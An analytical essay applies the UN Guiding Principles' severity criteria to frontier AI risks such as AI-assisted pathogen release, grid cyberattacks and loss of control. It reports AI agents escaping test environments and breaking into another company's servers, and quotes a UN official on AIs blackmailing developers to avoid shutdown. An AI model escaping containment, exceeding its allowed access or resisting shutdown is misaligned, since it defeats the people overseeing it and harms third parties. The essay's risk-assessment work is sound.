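# Ranking frontier AI risks by the severity criteria of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

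## What the Guiding Principles say about severity and priority

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles, each with a short commentary, on what states and companies should do about the harm business can do to people's rights. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, wrote them as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject from 2005 to 2011. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. They are not legally binding. Under the general clauses of the official text, the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), they create no new obligations in international law, and national law still determines when a company is liable. They set a standard of conduct for every company wherever it operates, including in countries whose laws require less.

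To meet that standard, a company carries out human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four steps. It assesses its actual and potential impacts on human rights, builds the findings into its decisions and acts on them, tracks whether its response works, and communicates what it has done. An actual impact has happened or is happening, and the company should remedy it. A potential impact, also called a human rights risk, may still happen, and the company should prevent or at least mitigate it.

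### Scale, scope and irremediability

Principle 14 introduces severity. Under it, all companies have the same responsibility to respect human rights, whatever their size, sector or ownership, but the effort they put into meeting it may vary with their size and the severity of their impacts. Ruggie wrote in the commentary: "Severity of impacts will be judged by their scale, scope and irremediable character."

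Principle 18 covers the assessment, in which a company identifies the impacts it may be involved in through its own activities or its business relationships. The company draws on human rights expertise, consults the people it may affect, and repeats the assessment before major decisions such as a product launch. According to the commentary, the assessment should identify "specific impacts on specific people" in the setting where the company works. That standard is hard to apply to a catastrophe whose victims nobody can identify in advance.

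Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address all its human rights impacts at once should first try to prevent and mitigate those that are most severe or that a delayed response would make irremediable.

None of this defines the three criteria. The UN human rights office did so a year later, in the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), usually known as the Interpretive Guide. Ruggie collaborated on it, which gives it unusual weight as evidence of what he meant, although it only complements the official commentary and cannot override it. Its definitions are these:

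- Scale is the gravity of the impact for those who suffer it. The word misleads, since in ordinary English "scale" suggests size or reach.
- Scope is the number of individuals whom the impact affects or will affect. The future tense matters: the office gives the delayed effects of environmental damage as an example.
- Irremediability means any limits on the ability to restore people to a situation at least the same as, or equivalent to, the one they were in before. Money counts only so far as it can bring about that restoration. Compensation for a lost wage may do so, while compensation for a death does not.

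A company can reasonably treat an impact as severe if it has any one of these characteristics. A fatal accident on a building site affects few people, but it is grave and irreversible. A leak of ten million customer records may do little harm to each customer and still be severe because of its scope. In practice, an impact often meets more than one criterion, because graver or more widespread harms tend to be harder to put right.

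An impact can count as severe by meeting just one criterion, so many impacts qualify, and a company cannot use the label alone to decide which to address first. In the commentary to Principle 24, Ruggie wrote that severity "is not an absolute concept in this context" and is relative to the other impacts the company has identified. Suppose the only serious impact on an AI developer's list is its model's wrongful rejection of loan applicants, which therefore ranks first. If the developer then adds a scenario in which the model helps someone release a pathogen, the wrongful rejections move down the list, though nothing has changed for the applicants. The ranking depends on which impacts the assessor identifies, and neither text provides weights for trading one criterion against another.

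Severity also depends on whose view of the harm the assessor takes. The Interpretive Guide gives the example of a company that damages land which an indigenous community owns but does not farm. The company may see a minor loss of property that a payment can settle, while the community may see a far greater harm because of the land's place in its culture and beliefs. A company learns this by consulting the community. The human rights office asks for particular attention to groups at higher risk of marginalisation, such as children, women, indigenous peoples and minorities.

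A company that finds it risks involvement in gross human rights abuse should always give that risk priority. International law has no uniform definition of the term, but the office's list includes genocide, slavery, torture, summary executions and systematic discrimination, and other violations can also count if they are grave and systematic. The list does not sort AI risks as one might expect. An automated hiring tool could produce systematic discrimination today, whereas an accident that killed millions without anyone's intent is not clearly on the list.

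### Priority as an order of work

Principle 24 sets the order in which a company addresses its human rights impacts, but the company remains accountable for all of them throughout. The Interpretive Guide notes that international human rights law has no hierarchy of rights. The case for ranking impacts is practical, since a company with many products, suppliers and partners may lack the resources to act on every harm immediately. Once it has addressed the most severe impacts, it turns to the next most severe, and this process is likely to continue indefinitely.

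Companies cannot offset harm in one place by doing good in another. The UN human rights office notes that human rights have no equivalent of a carbon offset. A developer therefore cannot use the medical benefits of its models to offset the injuries those models cause. Low probability alone also does not justify giving a severe potential impact lower priority, a rule that matters greatly for catastrophic risks.

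The drafting history supports reading priority as sequence, though the evidence is second-hand. Ruggie published a draft on 22 November 2010 and invited comments. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Critiques of Guiding Principles by Amnesty Intl., Human Rights Watch, FIDH, others* reports over 100 submissions, some of them hostile. The legal scholar Backer (2024), in *A First Reading of Definitive Text*, describes the March 2011 version as substantially revised. But Draft Principle 22 kept its wording when it became Principle 24, according to Backer (2025) in *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, a draft chapter that shares its main title with the Interpretive Guide.

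Ruggie changed the commentary in two places. He added at the start that companies should address all their adverse impacts, which Backer reads as a reminder that "prioritization was not waiver". He also removed the 2010 commentary's reference to cases "where the risk of irremediable impact is high" and instead recognised that a delayed response may affect remediability. In Backer's view, this second change gave irremediability a broader role.

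Backer does not draw this inference, but "where the risk is high" can be read as a condition about probability, under which an irreparable but unlikely harm would have had a weaker claim to come first. The final commentary has no such condition, so the edit moved the text away from likelihood. This is weak evidence about how to rank rare events, because "high risk" often just means "serious danger", and the change may have had nothing to do with them.

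Principle 24 also applies more narrowly than its frequent citation suggests. Backer stresses the word "necessary", which he reads to mean that a company may rank its impacts only when it really cannot deal with them together. The commentary's rule applies "in the absence of specific legal guidance", so a state could prescribe a different order by law. However, most national action plans on business and human rights leave out prioritisation, according to a survey by Salvador Herencia-Carrasco that Backer cites. The only plan he found that addressed Principle 24 directly was Norway's, under which companies should explain how they chose their priorities.

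Where a company looks for risks under Principle 17 can determine which ones it prioritizes under Principle 24. Principle 17 lets a company with too many suppliers and clients to examine each one concentrate its due diligence on the areas where the risk of harm is most significant. This is sensible for a clothing firm with thousands of factories, but risky for an AI developer. If the team that does the human rights assessment studies only how customers use the product now, it will not list a scenario in which the model escapes its operators' control, and the company will not rank that scenario, however severe it would be.

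### Salience and materiality

Companies usually call the most severe impacts under Principle 24 "salient issues", and they often confuse these with material ones. Salience starts from risk to people, while materiality, in its usual business sense, starts from risk to the company's revenue, legal position or share price. In *What are salient human rights issues?*, Shift, an organisation that several of Ruggie's former advisers joined or helped to found, draws the contrast more generally. Materiality depends on the audience or goal chosen, which may be shareholders and profit but may also be the welfare of society, whereas salience does not depend on such a choice.

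Ruggie makes the same distinction in the official commentary to Principle 17. He wrote that a company may include human rights in its ordinary risk management, provided that it goes beyond "material risks to the company itself, to include risks to rights-holders", the people whose rights the company could affect. The human rights office adds in the Interpretive Guide that a company may not treat these risks as a cost-benefit calculation, weighing the cost of preventing a harm against the cost of being held to account for it.

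Shift observes that risks to people and risks to the business converge strongly where the danger to people is greatest. This is plausible for ordinary corporate harms, since deaths in a factory bring lawsuits and lost contracts, but it holds less well for catastrophes. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, one a thousand times larger does no more financial damage to the company, so a materiality assessment will rate the two equally. Assessors who start from the harm to people can at least distinguish them.

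Salience, however, has two definitions in circulation, and for frontier AI they give opposite results.

The older definition of salient human rights issues appears in the Interpretive Guide, where the answer to question 23 equates them with the rights that a company is "most likely to have an impact on". Its examples follow the typical problems of each industry: labour rights in the supply chain for a footwear company, the right to health for a pharmaceutical company, and freedom of expression and privacy for an information technology company. However, the guide's glossary describes salient rights as those "most at risk", which leaves open whether salience depends on frequency or gravity.

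The later definition comes from the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework, a set of questions that Shift and the accountancy firm Mazars developed for corporate human rights reports. The framework's *Statement of Salient Issues* defines salient issues as the human rights "at risk of the most severe negative impact" through a company's activities or business relationships. The company first lists every right it could harm. It then ranks the potential impacts primarily by severity and secondarily by likelihood, while "retaining due attention to high-severity, low-likelihood impacts". An impact counts as potential if it has some likelihood of occurring.

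Under the first definition, a developer of AI models would list only privacy, expression and perhaps discrimination. It would leave out loss of control over a model, because the company is unlikely to cause it in a normal year. Under the second, loss of control could rank first. Two developers with the same products could therefore publish entirely different lists and each cite a respectable source.

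The second definition is better suited to deciding what to act on first. It matches Principle 24, which refers to the most severe impacts and does not mention the most frequent ones. It also matches the Interpretive Guide's answer on Principle 24, which makes severity the dominant factor. Question 23 concerns the policy commitment under Principle 16. That commitment is a public statement that will stand for years, so a company drafting it reasonably highlights the rights that its daily business affects. Assessors go wrong when they use Question 23's wording to set priorities.

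Even when a company ranks risks by severity, rare events can be left out of its published report. In due diligence, salience sets the order of work and the lower entries stay on the list, but in reporting it is also a cut-off, and the company reports in detail only on its salient issues. If the list is too long for a concise report, the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework allows the company to shorten it, for instance by focusing on the impacts most widespread in its operations or value chain. That option favours harms that already occur in many places. Outside assurance providers check whether the list includes what one would expect from the company's sector, business model and recent human rights problems, and whether the company can justify entries that one would not expect. These checks also favour harms that have already occurred, because a catastrophe that has never happened in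 the industry would not be among the company's recent problems.

### Frontier risks and present harms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Three dangers dominate discussion of the worst these models could do. The first is mass-casualty misuse, in which a person or group uses a model to help make or release a biological, chemical or other weapon that kills many people. The second is a cyberattack large enough to disable systems a population depends on, such as power, hospitals or payments. The third is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In the extreme version, the outcome is human extinction.

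Other AI harms are already happening. Automated screening rejects job applicants or borrowers on discriminatory grounds. Models expose personal data. People use image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, and workers who label training data spend their days reviewing violent or abusive material. An assessor can find and consult the victims of each of these harms, as Principle 18 requires.

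A single topic can include both actual and potential impacts. An intrusion that an AI system has already carried out against a company's servers is an actual impact and calls for remedy, while the collapse of a national grid under a similar attack is a potential one. If a developer lists only "cyberattack", it is therefore unclear which impact it is ranking.

The UN human rights office's B-Tech Project works out what the Guiding Principles mean for technology companies. In November 2023, after six months of research and consultation, it released three papers on generative AI, including a taxonomy of the human rights harms connected with the technology (UN B-Tech Project, *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, 2023).

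Under Principle 24, a developer that cannot address everything at once needs a single order of priority, since all the work draws on the same budget and many of the same staff. By the severity criteria, an event that could kill most people alive would seem to come first, because it exceeds any present harm in gravity, number of people affected and permanence. But the harms to be ranked also differ in kind. Some are injuries to identifiable people, with a record of how often they occur and what repair would cost, while others are events that have never happened and may never happen, so it is unclear whether one list can rank both.

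## Describing a catastrophic scenario as a harm to people's rights

Before an assessor can judge how severe "loss of control" or "biological misuse" would be, someone has to write down who would be hurt and how. Risk registers at AI companies often give only the name of the danger. The severity criteria can't be applied to a name alone, because scale, scope and irremediability all describe what happens to people.

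### What counts as an impact

The United Nations Interpretive Guide defines an adverse human rights impact as an action that takes away or weakens a person's ability to enjoy their rights. The UN human rights office gives the example of a factory or mine that pollutes a water source. The pollution is the action, and the loss to people who live nearby is the difference between the water they could drink before and the water they can drink now.

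The same definition covers potential impacts. The office sets no minimum probability for them, so an unlikely scenario can still describe an impact. A company's human rights risks are any risks that its operations may lead to an impact, and an AI developer's operations include training and releasing a model. The victim still suffers an impact if a criminal or the model itself commits the final act, although this affects what the company must do about the harm.

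The office also declines to assign particular rights to particular industries, because any company could in principle harm any right. A software firm therefore cannot treat the right to life as relevant only to mining and chemical companies.

A loss-of-control scenario passes this test easily. If an AI system that nobody could stop killed one person, that person could no longer enjoy any rights. The scenario is harder to fit to Principle 18, whose commentary calls for identifying specific people in a specific setting. "Humanity loses control of AI" specifies no place, no sequence of events and no group that would suffer first or most. By contrast, the villagers downstream of the mine are easy to find, and an engineer can work out which pipe to close.

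Specifics about a catastrophic scenario are useful even when everyone is at risk, because they show where to intervene. A developer can delay a release, restrict a feature or add monitoring only if it knows which of its decisions leads to the harm, and "everyone might die" does not help it choose among these. Identifying the people at risk also lets a company consult them and notice who is most exposed, though this matters less if all of them would die.

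### From a capability to a list of rights

BSR, a consultancy that carries out human rights assessments for companies, describes the usual way of writing impact statements in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025). Assessors go through a long list of internationally recognised rights one at a time and write down how the product could harm each. Under privacy, for example, they might write that a model's outputs could leak personal data from its training set. BSR accepts general statements for a study of generative AI as a whole but calls for more specific ones in an assessment of a single product. This is a sensible reading of Principle 18, so a developer deciding whether to release a particular model should write specific statements.

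For catastrophes, it works better to start with the model than with the list of rights, and to move forward through the capability, the event, the people harmed and the rights engaged. A disaster that kills millions damages nearly every right on the list, so an assessor who starts there ends up with twenty vague entries that describe the same event. BSR similarly recommends that red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, trace the path from each weakness to a harm to someone's rights.

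In an AI-assisted biological attack, the capability might be giving a person with little training laboratory advice that would otherwise require an expert. A capability harms nobody by itself, so an assessment that stops here has described the product but not a harm to people. The assessor should also consider what the model can do in combination with other tools. Testing single answers would miss a case BSR describes, in which a user asks a chatbot for pieces of code that are harmless separately and then assembles them elsewhere into a malicious program.

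The event is that someone who wants to kill many people uses the model's advice to make a pathogen and releases it in a city. Writing this down shows what else the harm requires, such as a person with the intent and the materials, and the failure of any safeguards between the model and the release. The developer or someone else could prevent the harm by acting on any of these conditions.

The disease would first harm people who live and work in the area, then the nurses, ambulance crews and relatives who care for them. Older people and people with weak immune systems would be more likely to die. If the disease spread from person to person, it would also reach countries with few hospital beds. The assessor cannot identify the victims in advance but can still learn from people like them. Where a company cannot reach those affected, BSR accepts consultation with independent experts, human rights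 defenders and civil society groups who can represent them. For this scenario, they could include a nurses' union, a disability organisation and public health officials from a poorer country.

A pathogen released in a city would first harm people's rights to life and health, and then other rights as the outbreak continues. Quarantine restricts freedom of movement and assembly, closed schools interrupt education, and people who cannot work lose their standard of living. A usable entry might read: "The model could help an untrained person make and release a pathogen, killing or disabling residents of a city and the health workers who treat them." The same entry should also cover the later effects, so that the assessor doesn't count one attack many times.

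Loss of control is harder to describe as a harm to people's rights because it is a condition rather than an event. People could lose the ability to shut down a system without its conduct harming anyone's rights. The assessor has to ask what the system might do once nobody can stop it, and the possibilities vary too much for a single entry.

| What happens | Who is harmed first | Main rights at stake |
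|---|---|---|
| An AI agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's servers | People whose personal data is on those servers | Privacy |
| An agent that its operators cannot shut down disables a hospital network or a power grid | Patients, and households that need electricity for heat, water or medical equipment | Life, health, adequate standard of living |
| Officials can no longer correct or withdraw a system that decides benefit claims | Claimants whom it wrongly refuses, above all those with no other income | Social security, equality |
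| Systems that nobody can stop kill most or all people | Everyone alive | Life, and with it every other right |

Something close to the case in the first row has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped supposedly controlled environments and broken into servers of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software, according to *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, an AFP report carried by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. A break-in at a company becomes a human rights impact if it exposes somebody's personal data or cuts somebody off from something they need. An assessor should use the incident as good evidence about the agents' capability.

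The last row describes the greatest harm in the least detail. An assessor can name relevant capabilities, such as long unsupervised planning or hiding actions from operators, and can say that everyone would be affected. The assessor can say little about the event in between, because nobody knows how such systems would kill people or whether they could. A single vivid story is a poor way to fill this gap, because every added detail makes the story less probable, and a reader who finds it far-fetched may then dismiss the whole class of scenarios. An assessor would do better to list the capabilities, give one or two illustrative paths and say that the actual path is unknown. Such an entry satisfies the definition of an impact but only partly satisfies Principle 18. That seems acceptable to me, because the entry's main use is to show the developer which capabilities to watch.

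### Mass threats to life in human rights law

Human rights bodies were describing possible mass death as a threat to rights long before frontier AI, mostly because of nuclear weapons. The UN Human Rights Committee is a body of independent experts that monitors how states apply the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. In a 1984 comment on the right to life, the Committee counted the design, testing, manufacture, possession and deployment of nuclear weapons "among the greatest threats to the right to life which confront mankind today". By including design, the Committee treated the technology as a threat to a right even before a weapon was used or victims could be identified.

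In 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee replaced that comment with a much longer one, *General comment No. 36*. It calls the right to life the supreme right and its protection the precondition for enjoying all other rights. Under it, states must protect life against "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private persons and entities, and a state may violate the right even if nobody dies. Ware's *The Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons Violates the Right to Life* highlights the Committee's conclusion that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "incompatible with respect for the right to ...". The Committee also named climate change as one of the most serious threats to the ability of present and future generations to enjoy that right.

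Two of the main dangers from frontier AI fit easily within this comment. On deliberate attacks, states must take preventive measures against foreseeable killings by terrorist groups and should reduce the spread of potentially lethal weapons to unauthorised people. The Committee also lists massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services, along with earthquakes and radioactive accidents, among the disasters states should plan for.

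Loss of control is not mentioned by name, so it is covered only if it is "reasonably foreseeable". Those who think it is can point to developers' own warnings and to agents that have already escaped their test environments. Sceptics can answer that escaping a test is a long way from mass killing, and that a danger without precedent is not foreseeable in the way that a terrorist attack is. I think the milder cases in the table are reasonably foreseeable, while the extreme one is open to dispute. Even for foreseeable threats from private actors, the Committee requires states to take only reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens.

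The best-known test of these ideas against a slow, collective danger is *Ioane Teitiota v. New Zealand* (2020), a case before the UN Human Rights Committee. New Zealand had refused Teitiota refugee status and deported him to Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific state. He complained that rising seas made his return a threat to his life. The Committee took note of a New Zealand tribunal's finding that climate change can cause harm through both sudden events and slow processes.

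The Committee accepted Teitiota's complaint for consideration because he had sufficiently shown a real risk to his right to life, according to State of the Planet, the news site of Columbia University's climate school. It then dismissed the claim on its merits, because it overturns a state's assessment only where that assessment was clearly arbitrary, manifestly wrong or a denial of justice. Teitiota had suggested that the islands would become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The Committee reasoned that this left time for Kiribati, with international help, to protect its people.

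General Comment 36 sets a high threshold for people resisting deportation. They must face a personal risk, and general conditions in the receiving country suffice only in the most extreme cases. Nearly every claim about AI would fail this test. A woman who argued that a developer's next model threatened her life would face the same danger as everyone else, and her opponents would say that there was still time to prevent it.

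A company should not use that threshold in its own assessment, which only lists potential impacts. The threshold is meant for deciding when an international body should overrule a government about one person's removal. For a company, the Committee's point about remaining time supports the opposite conclusion, because if a harm can still be prevented, that is a reason to record it now.

### What carries over to companies

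The Covenant binds states, and the Committee's comments and decisions interpret their obligations under it. The United Nations Interpretive Guide acknowledges that international human rights treaties generally place no direct legal obligations on businesses. A developer that leaves biological misuse off its list has therefore not breached General Comment 36.

Under Principle 12, companies should respect at least the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights, which includes the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A company therefore has good reason to follow the interpretation of the right to life given by the Human Rights Committee, the body that interprets the Covenant. If the Committee treats a foreseeable threat as a matter of the right to life before anyone has died, a developer can hardly say that its own risks fall outside human rights because they have not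 yet caused harm.

States have wider duties than companies. A state must protect people from third parties and maintain emergency services, whereas a company's basic responsibility is to avoid harming rights and to deal with harms in which it is involved. A developer therefore needs to examine whether its model would help someone start an epidemic, but it does not need to prepare for every epidemic.

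Human rights law also applies to companies indirectly, through states. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to regulate companies based in their territory whose activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people abroad, and to take account of international standards of corporate responsibility when they do. A government that hosts a frontier developer thus has some responsibility towards people in other countries whom the developer's models could kill. Whether the impact is "direct" is open to argument when a criminal's choice comes between the model and the deaths.

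The UN Human Rights Committee wrote in the same comment that states studying or developing weapons must always consider the effect on the right to life. This rule does not apply directly to general-purpose AI models, which are not weapons, but it is a useful precedent for assessing a dangerous technology before anyone deploys it.

### People not yet born, and people who never will be

Some catastrophes would hurt people who are not alive today. A released pathogen could become a permanent disease that infects children born twenty years later. The UN human rights office's definition of scope includes people whom an impact will affect later, and it does not exclude a person born in the meantime. Once she is born, she is an individual, and the earlier action has reduced her ability to enjoy her rights.

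In February 2023, a group of human rights experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations. The Principles argue that future generations hold rights under existing law because human rights instruments contain no time limit. States did not negotiate or adopt the document, so it does not bind governments or companies. Its influence depends on whether courts and UN bodies find the reasoning persuasive. An assessor can cite it to support counting people not yet born among the victims, but should not present it as settled law.

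Extinction raises a different problem, because the Maastricht Principles define future generations as those that do not yet exist but will exist. If everyone dies, no later generation will exist, so on a literal reading extinction would violate no future person's rights.

Many people who worry about extinction think that counting harms to individuals misses the main loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends everything that later people might have done and enjoyed. An assessor who counts harms to individuals would rank the two differences the other way round. With a little over eight billion people alive, the first war would kill about eight billion, and the second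 would kill roughly 80 million more.

A defender of the human rights approach could accept this and reply that rights belong to people, and that someone who is never conceived has no right to have been born. Otherwise, every couple who decided against having children would be violating somebody's rights. I find that reply convincing as an account of rights, but it doesn't refute Parfit's point as a claim about value. An assessment can include both if it keeps them separate. The entry on extinction should rest on the deaths of people alive when it happens, and a note can add that some readers will think the loss far greater for reasons that human rights do not cover. The deaths alone put extinction among the gravest entries on any list, so the note matters mainly when a company has to choose between work against extinction and work against a disaster that some people would survive.

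### What the rights vocabulary leaves out

BSR considers most harms to people and society to be human rights impacts as well, but acknowledges that its method may not cover some relevant risks. Its examples are broad questions about the role of generative AI in society and effects that do not concern people. It also warns that a framework built around individuals may not deal adequately with harms to society as a whole.

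Counting only harms to people's rights excludes fewer catastrophic risks than one might fear. Mass death counts, whatever its cause. Ecological collapse counts through its effects on the people who depend on the ecosystem, and BSR's own list of rights includes a healthy environment. Animal suffering is excluded except where it affects people, and so would be any harm to AI systems themselves.

A loss of control without bloodshed is difficult to describe as a harm to people's rights. Suppose AI systems gradually took over most economic and political decisions, and nobody could reverse the arrangement. Each person might still keep her income, home and health. An assessor could point to the right to political participation, since voting would no longer change anything, and to the right of peoples to self-determination, which is in the first article of both 1966 human rights covenants. Those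 rights cover much of the harm, but they do not obviously cover the idea that humanity as a whole should decide its own future. A harm that builds up through many companies' products is also hard to assign to one of them. BSR concludes that human rights assessment should not be the only method a company uses, and that conclusion applies here. Anything the assessor cannot honestly express as a harm to someone's rights belongs in a separate record, where the company can still see it.

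The UN B-Tech Project's 2023 taxonomy of generative AI harms has a similar gap because its headings are rights, such as freedom from physical and psychological harm, privacy, and taking part in public affairs. A mass poisoning or an attack on a hospital would fit under physical harm, but loss of control and extinction have no headings of their own. The taxonomy is therefore useful for checking which rights a scenario would damage, but not for discovering scenarios. A team that uses it as a checklist may think of harassment and dangerous advice under physical harm and never consider a system that its operators cannot stop.

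### Türk's statement of September 2026

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened the 63rd session of the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 by saying that he shared the concerns of industry insiders that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". The UN's transcript, Türk (2026), in *HRC 63*, includes this sentence. The UN's edited press text, UN Geneva's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, omits it but keeps his call for "cast iron guarantees" on safety and security.

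Türk also described loss of control. He said that an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". He asked the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines, called for independent verification, and announced that he would write to AI companies. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The transcript contains none of those names, although it has gaps where he spoke in other languages.

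The speech matters here because his office published the Interpretive Guide, but it created no legal duty, and the Council he addressed cannot bind states. He introduced AI as one of several unfamiliar "threats to our rights", which makes it harder to argue that existential risk falls outside human rights work. But he did not name the rights at stake or compare the danger with other harms. After the passage on safety, he added that the world also needs to consider AI's human rights impacts on employment practices, democracy and the environment. The single word "also" is weak evidence that he saw existential risk as something other than a human rights impact, and his introduction suggests otherwise.

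His office was more concrete, saying that the risks included disruption to services, communications and democratic systems, according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). An assessor can work with that list because they can find out which of a service's users would be in danger within a day of losing it.

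## Judging scale, scope and irremediability

After describing a scenario as a harm to people's rights, an assessor has to grade its severity. The Guiding Principles name three criteria but supply no grades, so practitioners have built their own scales. BSR and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national human rights institution, have each published one for digital products. Both scales work tolerably for harms such as biased hiring or leaked data, but not for harms as large as those in the catastrophic scenarios.

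### Two grading scales

BSR grades each criterion on five levels, because many companies already use five-point scales for business risks and can then enter human rights impacts in the same system. A company may attach scores to the levels, as here:

| Level | Scope: share of the relevant population affected | Scale: harm to physical, mental, civic or material well-being | Remediability: whether a remedy restores people to their earlier position |
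|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smallest range | Indirect and/or minimal | It would |
| 2 | Limited range | Indirect and/or moderate | It probably would |
| 3 | Majority | Direct and/or serious | It might help |
| 4 | Larger majority | Lasting | It rarely can |
| 5 | A significant part or all | Irreversible | It will not |

BSR adapts these levels to each assessment, for instance by setting numerical ranges that fit a product's reach. It calls the exercise "more of an art than a science" and warns that numbers should not constrain the assessor's judgement.

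The Danish scale has only three grades but sets fixed percentages. Kernell and Veiberg (2020), in *Phase 3*, adapted it to digital products from the institute's earlier work:

| Grade | Scope | Scale | Irremediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Over 20% of the population in the area, or over 50% of an identifiable group | May cause death, or health effects that could greatly reduce the quality or length of life | Difficult or impossible to remedy |
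| B | Over 10% of the population, or 10–50% of a group | Cuts access to basic necessities or important public services, or damages something people value highly | Possible to remedy, but not easy |
| C | Over 5% of the population, or under 10% of a group | All other impacts | Easy to remedy |

Kernell and Veiberg give the example of an algorithm that helps judges sentence defendants by predicting whether they will flee or reoffend. Defendants cannot appeal the prediction. Its errors may harm few people, but those people are mainly indigenous, so scope gets a B. Scale gets an A because the algorithm damages the right to a fair trial. Irremediability gets a B because a court can correct a sentence but cannot give back the years a prisoner spent away from his family. They suggest that the overall impact might be of high severity.

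They reached that result by judgement rather than by adding up the letters, and they gave an unfair trial an A for scale even though their own table lists only death and serious damage to health at that grade. This is a sensible way to use the scale, but two assessors with the same table could easily reach different results.

### Scope

For a product already in use, most of the evidence on scope comes from counting. The company knows roughly how many users it has and where they live, and complaints give some idea of how many people a fault has hurt. Judging the scope of a scenario that has never happened requires other evidence, such as an epidemiologist's estimate of infections or a list of the hospitals that depend on one power station.

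Dunstan Allison-Hope of BSR describes a method called futures thinking in a contribution to the guidance by Kernell and Veiberg. The assessor takes a plausible development, works out its first consequences, then the consequences of those, and compares all of them with a list of human rights. His example is a world full of driverless cars, in which a car might identify a wanted passenger and trap him inside until the police arrive. An assessor who considered only the first consequences of an attack on a power grid would underestimate its scope, because they would miss most of the people harmed. Hospitals lose electricity, their patients move to neighbouring hospitals, and people there with unrelated illnesses go untreated.

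Scope was of little help in ranking harms when BSR applied the criteria to generative AI as a whole. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (BSR, 2025) covers everyone from the suppliers of training data to the people who type in prompts, and draws on desk research, interviews and BSR's unpublished assessments of particular products. Billions of people may feel the effects of this technology, and BSR concluded that the scope of a harm is almost always likely to be very large.

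A criterion doesn't help rank risks if every risk scores high on it. If leaked data, biased answers and dangerous advice all get the top level for scope, the assessor has to rank them by scale and remediability alone.

Some of this saturation is avoidable. BSR estimates scope from usage, which gives the number of people a harm could reach, but a chatbot with 500 million users might leak the personal data of only 5,000. An assessor who counts the people a specific scenario would hurt will get a wider spread of scores. Counting victims instead of users matters even more for catastrophes, because most victims of a pathogen or a failed power grid would never have used the model.

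Both scales also measure scope as a share of some population, so the grade depends on which population the assessor picks. A pathogen that killed a million people in a city of four million would get an A under the Danish percentages. If the same million deaths were spread across the world, they would come to about 0.012 per cent of humanity and get a C, unless the victims belonged disproportionately to some identifiable group. An assessor should therefore always write the estimated number of people next to the grade.

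The scope figure also has to cover the same people as the scale grade. An epidemic might kill a million people and confine two billion to their homes. Grading scale by the deaths and scope by the confinement would describe an epidemic that killed two billion. The assessor can avoid this by listing the two groups on separate lines within one entry.

### Grave harm to a small group

Assessors have good reason to measure shares, because absolute numbers alone would let mild harm to millions keep outranking grave harm to a few. Kernell and Veiberg give the example of a harm on a communication platform that affects 0.1 per cent of users, who make up 25 per cent of a religious minority. They consider the second figure more relevant, and it raises the grade for scope to a B.

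*Phase 3* (Götzmann, Bansal et al., 2020), the corresponding chapter of the Danish institute's general toolbox, describes a case in which ten separate impacts each affect five people out of a hundred. Each impact looks minor on its own. But if the same five people suffer all ten, perhaps because they are indigenous or disabled, the impacts may amount to systematic discrimination. An assessor can only detect this by identifying who is affected by each impact.

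A harm is also graver for people who are more vulnerable to it. In another of their examples, a company's use of land moves a village's water point from 200 metres away to two kilometres, which is far worse for people who walk than for those with vehicles. A two-day power cut would inconvenience most households but could kill someone who relies on a breathing machine at home. BSR looks for vulnerable people by asking whether the law, social custom or practical circumstances such as poverty put a group at a disadvantage, and whether some people, such as undocumented migrants, have to stay hidden.

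Attention to identifiable groups keeps people on an AI developer's list of risks who would otherwise be left off. The workers who label violent material for training data may number a few hundred at one contractor. If most of them develop lasting psychological injuries, the harm rates an A for scope on the Danish scale, because it affects over half of an identifiable group, and an A for scale. Women whose faces appear in fake sexual images are few compared with a model's users, but they are also an identifiable group with a grave injury.

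Measuring scope as a share of the affected group gives the same grade to a harm that reaches most of a few hundred workers and one that reaches most of humanity. An assessor who wants to protect small groups and also distinguish a local disaster from a global one needs both the share and the number of people affected.

### Scale

Evidence on scale comes from people who have suffered a harm and from professionals who treat or study it. Doctors can describe what a disease does to survivors, and social workers can describe what happens to a family that loses its benefits.

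Scale is hard to judge for general-purpose AI because the same output can do very different amounts of harm depending on how it is used. A wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer does no harm to a student writing an essay, but it may kill a sick relative if someone uses it to treat them. A company that trains the underlying model often does not know which products others will build on it. For this reason, BSR found scale much harder to estimate than scope. It judged scale only at a high level and noted that it would vary from case to case.

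Catastrophic scenarios mostly avoid this problem because their descriptions supply the context. If an entry reads "the model could help someone release a pathogen that kills residents of a city", the scale of the harm is death, and further research on how the model is used won't change that. This makes an event nobody has seen easier to grade than a chatbot error that happens every day, though it remains uncertain whether the event would ever occur.

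This makes it easy to compare risks unfairly. An assessor may describe a catastrophe by its worst outcome and a present harm by its typical one, taking "biological misuse" to mean a million deaths and "wrong medical advice" to mean some confusion. Yet most attempts at biological misuse might fail, and wrong medical advice sometimes kills. Grading both at a reasonable worst case, or splitting each into a typical and a severe version, would make the comparison fair.

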